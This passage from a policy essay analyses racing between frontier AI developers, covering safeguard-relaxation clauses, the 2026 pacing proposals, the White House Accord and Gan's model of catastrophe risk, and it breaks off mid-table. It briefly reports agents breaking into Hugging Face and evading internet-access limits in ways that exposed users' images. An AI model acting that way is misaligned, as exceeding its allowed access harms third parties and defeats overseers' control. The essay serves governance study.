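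Safeguards are even harder to compare. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't plan around them, so an outsider who tests the model sees only part of what protects it. Different techniques can also work equally well, and B may wrongly conclude that A's model is unprotected because it lacks the kind of filter B uses.

Judging total risk requires defining a "meaningful" increase, or a "small" one in Anthropic's old wording, and neither company gave a figure. B would also need to know how many attackers would switch models and whether they could combine the models.

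If B had an 80 percent chance of getting each judgment right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. Some mistakes would do the public no harm. For example, if B overestimated A's safeguards, it would keep its own in place. But a company under competitive pressure is more likely to make the mistake that saves it money, and OpenAI's clause does not require an independent body to check the result.

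### Gradual erosion and sudden drops

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each developer judges its own increase accurately. Suppose that the industry's models create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. One developer relaxes a safeguard, which adds 0.1 percentage points, and calls the change small. Another developer then takes the new level as its baseline and does the same. After ten such changes, the risk has doubled to 2 percent.

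The later steps even look smaller than the earlier ones, because the first raises the existing risk by 10 percent and the last by only about 5 percent. If developers instead treated any 10 percent increase over the current level as small, ten steps would bring the risk to 2.6 percent.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that common industry practices, of which a fixed baseline would be one, might help. If developers had to measure every change against the original 1 percent and could not together exceed it by more than 0.3 points, the fourth relaxation would break the limit. Someone would have to keep the running total, because if five developers each relax their safeguards twice, each has only 0.2 points to report.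 Adding up such figures also raises problems.

The same doubling could happen almost at once. Suppose five developers each contribute 0.2 points to the 1 percent. One abandons its safeguards and its contribution doubles, which brings the total to about 1.2 percent. The other four invoke their clauses and lower their safeguards to almost the same level, and the total approaches 2 percent within weeks. The first developer's models account for only about a fifth of the increase, and the rest comes from companies that followed their policies.

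A sudden drop in safeguards is at least easy to see, so it might provoke a public backlash or government action, especially if the companies admit what they are doing, as OpenAI has promised. If safeguards erode gradually, there is no obvious moment to object.

### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is its main defence against a race to the bottom, and it limits how far safeguards can fall at each step. If developer A's safeguards stop 60 percent of dangerous requests and developer B's stop 95 percent, B may not go below 60. If both companies follow the rule and judge each other correctly, the process ends there, because A has no rival with weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own.

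It may not end if they misjudge each other. Suppose that both companies' safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, but each believes that the other's stop 10 percentage points fewer than they really do. Each is willing to lower its own to 2 points above what it believes the other's to be:

| Developer that moves | What it believes about its rival | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|
| A | B stops 80% | 82% |
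| B | A stops 72% | 74% |
| A | B stops 64% | 66% |
| B | A stops 56% | 58% |

At every step, the developer wrongly believes that it is still the more protective of the two. Each move takes it 8 points below its rival, which is the 10-point error minus the 2-point margin. If each company kept a margin of at least 10 points, neither would fall below the other's true level, and safeguards would not start to fall. OpenAI's framework requires the company to be "more protective" but does not specify a margin.

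The other conditions could stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards that far. Each time, it would have to conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. That should become harder as the changes accumulate, as long as OpenAI measures the increase from the starting point and not just from the previous step.

OpenAI must also share information to show that it remains more protective, but this may not stop the descent. Suppose that A reports its true level after every change, so B no longer misjudges A, but A still underestimates B by 10 points. A drops to 82, B lowers its own level to 84, A responds by dropping to 76, and B follows to 78. The descent is slower but continues. To stop it, A would need accurate information about B's safeguards, but OpenAI's clause requires disclosure only from the company that lowers its own.

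## Whether restraint spreads as haste does

If developers copy one another's cuts to safeguards, they might copy one another's precautions too, as players tended to do in Domingos and Han's race game. A can also make B safer by waiting. If A's release would have led B to drop two weeks of testing, A's delay removes B's reason to drop them, even if B has no wish to follow A's example. But B might instead use the delay to overtake A.

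### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that this kind of imitation will produce a "race to the top", and cites that hope as a reason for founding Anthropic. In Amodei's account, a careful developer publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt. Its commercial success shows them that precautions are affordable. It attracts researchers who care about safety, so rivals have to match its practices to compete for staff. Its published risk analyses give customers and governments a standard they can demand of every developer.

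The most specific part of the argument concerns recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

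Amodei admits that a leading company has the most influence on others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) as well as towards better safety. If even the most careful company's standards are inadequate, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the faster race.

Suppose, using invented figures, that four developers each have a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful fifth developer enters with a risk of 0.4 percent. The fifth developer lowers the total risk only if it produces a net reduction of more than about 0.1 percentage points in each of the others' risk, counting any risk that the extra competition adds.

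### What spread after 2023

Safety frameworks are a good test of the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. California then made publishing a framework compulsory for large developers. The spread of frameworks is roughly what the argument predicts, but governments had also pushed for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, so some may have been responding to governments more than to Anthropic.

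Looser rules may have spread the same way. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals came six months after Anthropic's broad one, although the timing does not prove OpenAI copied it.

Publishing a policy, which places little burden on a company, was the practice that spread most widely. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do can be a heavy burden, and Anthropic, which pioneered these policies, weakened its own promise in February 2026. The evidence for a race to the top is therefore stronger for precautions that burden companies little than for those that burden them heavily.

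### The turn to pacing in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident he thought every company should treat as if it had happened to them.

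He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of more capable ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time to study these problems directly.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei's essay also links to an open letter on pacing that employees of frontier developers had organised.

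OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made similar proposals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* (2026), Altman wrote a few days later that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for legislation, though he distinguished pacing from stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted this would have drawbacks.

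OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says the pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

Anthropic's delay came later and for different reasons. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and Amodei said that no incident had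 prompted the decision.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Two analyses use a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long such waits would delay advances in AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delay to the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

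| Wait before each new model assists research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The gains are small, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would by itself postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. These forecasts cover only timing and do not show how much safer the models would be when they arrived.

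### Whether any rival slowed in response

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry would adjust as its confidence in safety grew. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model.

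OpenAI had supported the idea earlier, although the timing looks like imitation. It called for shared safety principles in November 2025, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged industry limits a week before Amodei's second essay (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Altman's remarks to staff also seem to have preceded Amodei's first essay.

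The pauses themselves are no clearer as evidence that restraint spreads. OpenAI paused about two months before Anthropic's delay, so it can't have been responding to Anthropic. Anthropic might have been following OpenAI, but Amodei's stated worry was the break-in at Hugging Face, not the risk of looking less careful than a rival that had paused. One company's accident may therefore have slowed another more than its restraint did. Both companies also faced the same acceleration in AI research, which could have led each to slow down independently.

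No developer is known to have delayed a model because Anthropic delayed one. Early December is too soon to expect much, because the six weeks are not over. Evidence of a response would include a rival's training or release schedule from before 30 November, a later schedule with more time for safety work, and a document or witness connecting the change to Anthropic's announcement. It would also have to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity.

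A smaller response would be harder to detect. If Anthropic's delay persuaded a rival to keep two weeks of tests it would otherwise have dropped, the rival would release its model on the date it had planned, and outsiders would see no change.

### The White House Accord

The most widely shared commitment of 2026 does not limit speed. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord has four layers of controls and audits:

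- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

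The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

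The audits could still affect a race by making cuts to testing harder to hide. If B dropped two weeks of tests, an outside auditor might notice and tell the board. But none of the four layers sets a minimum testing period or delays a release, so B could sign the accord and still release two weeks early if its remaining controls worked as intended.

### What slowing down might cost

One objection to pacing is that it may hand the lead to a less careful developer, which would then attract more customers and researchers. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

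How much Anthropic loses by delaying a release depends on what the delay slows. If Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic gives up little of its research lead, although it may lose sales while its next model is late. Amodei also thinks that a company in second place can still lead a race to the top, though with less influence, and this weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what.

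Critics also suspect that leading companies want common rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is most plausible for rules with high fixed costs. For example, an embedded team of evaluators may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. By contrast, a speed limit that applies only at the frontier gives smaller developers time to catch up.

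Keeping newcomers out could make AI safer, though more expensive. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. Competition law is also an obstacle to private agreements, because a joint promise to delay products can look like a cartel. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges.

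The most influential objection in Washington concerns China. Fortune (2026) reported that when Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Even advocates of pacing accept part of this argument. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

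Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that China would catch up long before then. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he thinks American companies should resume, but go only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

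### Whether the race with China is overstated

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the contest has no finish line. A country that gains an advantage in AI keeps it only until others catch up, and customers can switch easily between similar products. They also argue that racing helps the follower. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that models could improve greatly by reasoning for longer, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

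Restraint may spread without anyone choosing to imitate it. A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries will slow down when the leader does, because it has less to copy. The effect is weaker for a rival that can make the next discovery itself.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest where AI is used to improve AI. They accept that a small lead could become permanent if each model greatly accelerated work on the next, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They wrote in May 2026, before the summer when, according to Amodei, using AI to improve AI drastically sped up progress. But faster progress at the frontier does not prove that the leader can keep its discoveries secret.

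Believing in a race can also help create one. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country may treat the other's investment as a threat and respond by investing more. A visible American slowdown might interrupt this cycle, but only if the Chinese government believed the slowdown was real.

### From private intentions to common rules

A developer that privately intends to be careful gives its rivals no reason to be careful too. Announcing the intention may not help much either. A company gains when its rivals relax, whether or not it keeps its word, so rivals have reason to doubt the announcement.

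Han and colleagues' game shows how confident a rival might need to be. When the risk of a setback is 70 percent, each developer does best by matching the other. Playing safe is then B's best choice only if B is at least about 82 percent sure that A will do the same. An announcement that raises B's confidence from 70 to 90 percent therefore makes playing safe its best choice, but one that raises it from 50 to 70 percent does not.

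A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt whoever made it and be easy to detect. Anthropic's pretraining delay is expensive, which suggests the company is serious, but rivals can't watch its computers to confirm that training has not begun. They would find it even harder to tell whether Anthropic had used a new model for research after 10 days instead of 14. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

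OpenAI has tried to make progress more visible by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. But the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't inspect. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning, 凤凰网 reports.

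In some races, even a fully credible promise of restraint from one developer won't persuade its rival to hold back. When the risk of a setback in Han and colleagues' game is 60 percent, B earns 0.2 more by cutting corners even if it is certain that A won't. OpenAI similarly calls the incentives of commercial and national competition hard to escape, and supports an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

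A common rule can change B's payoffs as well as its beliefs. In the same game, an expected penalty of more than 0.2 for playing unsafe makes safety B's best choice if B thinks A will comply. An expected penalty of more than 0.6 makes safety B's best choice whatever A does. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to be four times the expected penalty, which means more than 2.4 to meet the higher threshold.

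OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, including standards for when development should slow or stop. Its November proposal does not specify the first threshold, the evidence a developer would need to pass it, or who could order a pause. Amodei's plan for legislation would go further by letting the government block both commercial releases and internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

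## How much risk the contest adds in a calibrated model

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how much danger a common rule might remove. In its main example, three developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If all three followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, the chance would be 6 percent. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how a developer's reasons to hurry combine.

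### The takeoff period

The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and serving customers. In the main example, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

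Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. A developer needs about 15 months to get halfway through takeoff and three more to finish. Halving its research share to 25 percent lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to 22, partly because a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

The danger depends on capability, speed and safety knowledge:

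hazard rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Gan assumes both rise as models improve. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month when safety research gets 5 percent of computing power. A year of this research cuts every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

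Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same takeoff model, calculates that the hazard rate at full speed climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. A month at the final rate would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. About three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff period, and the model assumes that the danger ends when that period does.

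### When another month of delay is worthwhile

A month of delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds a month of exposure to models already in use. V is the net fall in cumulative hazard when every developer arrives a month later, where 1 percent means a fall of 0.01. At the racing speed, the extra knowledge adds 10.8 percent to V and the extra exposure subtracts 2.6 percent, so V is a little over 8 percent. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

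In the main example, V is larger when developers put more into research, so they slow down until V falls to the level at which another month is no longer worthwhile. Gan calls this level the hurdle, and it depends on who decides.

Under a common rule, everyone arrives a month later. The developers' profits also come a month later, which makes them worth less by the monthly discount rate r, here 0.25 percent. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. Another month is worthwhile as long as

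V ≥ r

Now suppose that each of N developers decides alone, but that arriving early doesn't help it win. Each contributes 1/N of the hazard they share, so a developer that waits a month reduces it by only V/N, while still losing r. It waits only if V/N ≥ r, or

V ≥ Nr

With three developers, the hurdle rises from 0.25 percent to 0.75 percent because each developer ignores the protection its delay gives the other two, which is the hazard externality.

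In the full race, arriving early also improves a developer's odds of commercial leadership. A developer that arrives after T months wins with probability e^(−κT) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the developers. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a developer that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

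The calculation also requires the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, which Gan writes as π. In the example, the prize is worth three times as much as each surviving company is worth without it. If each company's worth without the prize is one unit, the prize makes up three of the six units in total, so π is 0.5.

When all three developers are level, waiting a month lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it 2.5 percent of its expected value, or κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols. Adding the cost of later profits, a developer waits only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

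V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The hurdle is now 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Gan also considers a case where the contest remains but each developer counts the whole hazard from its own research. The four cases are:

| Reasons to hurry besides discounting | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
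| None (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Both (race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

If computing power keeps doubling every six months, it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, and 0.06 percent of it is then more than the developer's entire supply at the start. A research share that small is therefore not a complete halt. The result relies on that growth continuing for almost six years.

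The common rule also maximises only the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

A government worried about foreign competitors might not accept such a long delay. If the rule may add at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. The risk for the world as a whole may be higher. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign developer that starts six months behind and keeps racing. In that case, a monthly limit on risk and a waiting period before new models may assist research both make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the risk worldwide. This is because they slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when its rival can catch up with very capable models of its own.

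### Two forces that multiply

Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. The hazard externality alone raises it to 12 percent, and the contest alone raises it to 33 percent. Together they raise it to 75 percent, an increase of 69 percentage points, which is about twice the sum of their separate effects.

This is because the hazard externality multiplies whatever a developer gains from speed. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs V to be three times as large before it will wait. Without the contest, this raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent, and developers still go very slowly. With the contest, it raises the hurdle from 2.75 to 8.25 percent, and developers put half of their computing power into research.

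The share of the added risk due to the contest therefore depends on whether we remove the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent, which matches the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect among its causes.

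For a policy decision, the order depends on which measures are already in place. A regulator who made the prize independent of speed today, while developers still ignored most of the harm they might do to one another, would get the larger reduction. The same measure would achieve much less if a liability law already made each developer account for all the hazard it created.

In the model, both forces would disappear if every developer published its capability research immediately. All of them would advance together, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also raise the danger of the one frontier they shared, so each would take the whole hazard into account. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases fall well short of this, because developers publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

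### Adding developers

More developers could make AI more dangerous just because more of them could cause a catastrophe. To exclude this effect, Gan divides the hazard from each developer by the number of developers. Three developers at a given research share create the same total hazard as two at that share, so the total changes only if the developers change their speed. Each newcomer in Gan's model also brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms.

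| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The rise from 53 to 75 to 81 percent therefore comes only from changes in the developers' behaviour. Each added developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer accounts for a smaller share of the hazard. A fifth developer makes no further difference, because the other four already put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research.

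However, developers race faster partly because Gan divides by N. If the hazard per developer stays fixed instead, developers do not count a smaller share of their own hazard when a newcomer joins. Gan's formula then gives a hurdle of about 8.0 percent with four developers, compared with 8.3 percent with three. The three existing developers would slow down a little, because the prize is a smaller part of what each can expect. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, but now because the fourth developer adds its own danger. An untested assumption therefore determines whether a newcomer makes its rivals' AI more dangerous or only adds its own danger to theirs.

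### When one developer holds back

Suppose that developer A alone adopts the research share that would be best as a common rule:

| A's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when A almost stops, industry-wide risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would under the common rule. Most of that reduction comes from A itself. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61 percent. Their slowing lowers it by only about 4 more points, so in this example A's restraint spreads to them weakly.

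When A slows down, B's chance of winning rises, and B may either slow down too or speed up. If the prize is most of what B could hope to gain, B now has more to lose in a catastrophe and slows down. If the prize is small compared with what B would keep anyway, and there are three or more developers, B speeds up because the added benefit of speed outweighs having more to lose. Extra speed changes a developer's chance of winning most when that chance is close to a half, and A's restraint moves B's chance towards a half.

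Gan finds that, with N developers, rivals slow down in response to a small change by A only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times as much as each company is worth without it. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's example has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so a very small change by A would produce no response.

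These results may understate what restraint can achieve, because each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. Developer A therefore cannot offer to stay slow only as long as developer B does, which firms can do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### More safety research, but a faster race

Gan's model has no direct counterpart to B's decision to drop two weeks of testing, because Gan fixes every developer's safety share at 5 percent. A hurried developer is more dangerous in this model only because it reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Gan fixes the share because customers' payments don't count in the developers' payoffs, so a developer free to choose could move computing power from customers to safety without lowering its own payoff, and would do so. The model therefore can't show whether competition makes developers neglect safety, which is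 the main concern in the earlier race models.

Suppose a rule requires every developer to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5 to 25 percent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. If developers kept 50 percent for capability research, Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But each developer risks less by hurrying when the race is safer, so they raise their capability share to 75 percent, the most the rule allows, and the chance falls only to about 54 percent. Faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the rule's benefit, and it might cancel more if the developers had any computing power left to move.

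Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge and the developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the developers would respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Gan expects a similar offset if the White House Accord's audits improve safety work.

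Extra safety effort is still worthwhile in all these examples, because developers offset only part of the gain. But a speed rule that applies to all developers does much more, lowering the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent when the safety share is 25 percent.

### What the model assumes

Gan takes the main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes a scenario with three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover if the companies go at full speed. It suggests that strict limits on each company's risk could reduce this chance to about 40 percent. The forecasters offer these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan works out how productive safety research is by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would also reduce the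 risk to 40 percent.

The split of computing power is also illustrative. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a different example, with 64 percent for capability research and 19 percent for customers. If Gan assumes that racing developers put 75 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe rises to 79 percent, but removing the contest still closes about 92 percent of the gap.

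A more serious limitation is that Gan does not derive the speed of the race from evidence about the prize. Gan assumes that racing developers choose a research share of 50 percent and then sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. Discounting and the hazard externality explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points. If real developers also hurry for reasons that the model omits, such as a belief that their own AI would be the safest, the calculation attributes the effect of those reasons to the contest too.

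The result is sensitive to this fitted value. If a head start matters half as much, developers choose 8 percent research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it matters twice as much, they race at the maximum speed and the chance is 81 percent.

### A lower starting risk

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, an estimate that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan's percentages imply the following:

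| | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% | 10% |
| Contest only | 33% | 8% |
| Both | 75% | 25% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed before the externality | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed after it | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest and the hazard externality still strengthen each other. Their separate effects sum to about 11 points, but together they add 21. On average, the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does, so Gan's claim that the contest matters most depends on a high starting risk.

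A lower risk also makes the fitted contest far weaker. With a 75 percent risk, a year's head start must multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5 to explain why the developer races at 50 percent. With a 25 percent risk, multiplying them by about 1.1 is enough, because the developer has less danger to ignore. We would need separate evidence on how much customers and investors reward a head start to know which multiplier is closer to the truth.

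Below a starting risk of about 11.8 percent, the model no longer fits the assumed speed, at which developers put half of their computing power into research. At 10 percent, for example, V is only 0.63 percent at that speed, below the 0.75 percent hurdle without any contest, so developers would go faster even if speed did nothing to help them win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates. If it isn't, the hazard externality and ordinary impatience are enough to explain a race at the assumed speed.

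The model also fails when delay reduces risk too little. If the 12-month pause left a risk above about 49 percent instead of 40 percent, no value of κ would make developers choose a 50 percent research share. The same would be true if more than about 79 percent of the hazard came from models in use, since waiting prolongs that danger.

Gan also cannot fit a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, V is highest at 16 percent research and then falls. A developer whose rivals put 50 percent into research would do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as it could. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, developers race at the maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent. With a 36-month takeoff and the same κ, they put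 33 percent into research and the chance is 66 percent.

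## When total risk exceeds the sum of separate assessments

A regulator might assess the total risk from several companies by asking each to estimate its own risk and adding up the answers. The true total could be higher or lower than this sum, depending on how the companies affect one another and how often their catastrophes would coincide.

Write v(S) for the probability of at least one catastrophe, over some stated period, when the developers in the set S are active. For example, v(A) is the probability when only A is active, and v(A, B) is the probability when both A and B are. Risk is superadditive if, for any two separate groups of developers S and T,

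v(S and T together) > v(S) + v(T)

To estimate the risk if only A were active, we have to decide what B's users would do. Suppose A and B each have 100 million users and a 1 percent risk of a serious accident. If B did not exist and all its users went to A, A's risk might be about 2 percent. The examples below assume instead that A has the same users with or without B, so v(A) is A's stand-alone risk.

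### Boole's inequality

Boole's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, seems to rule superadditivity out. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. For two developers,

P(A or B causes a catastrophe) = P(A does) + P(B does) − P(both do)

The last term can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the sum. This is true whether or not the events are independent, and race responses can't change it. If B hurries because of A, that raises both B's probability and the sum.

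The total can only exceed the sum of the stand-alone risks, which stop being accurate once developers respond to one another.

Suppose that three independent developers each have a stand-alone risk of 1 percent. If they ignore one another, the total is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. Now suppose that each developer's risk rises to 1.5 percent when it has one active rival and to 2 percent when it has two:

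| Active developers | Actual risk of each | Total risk | Sum of actual risks | Sum of stand-alone risks |
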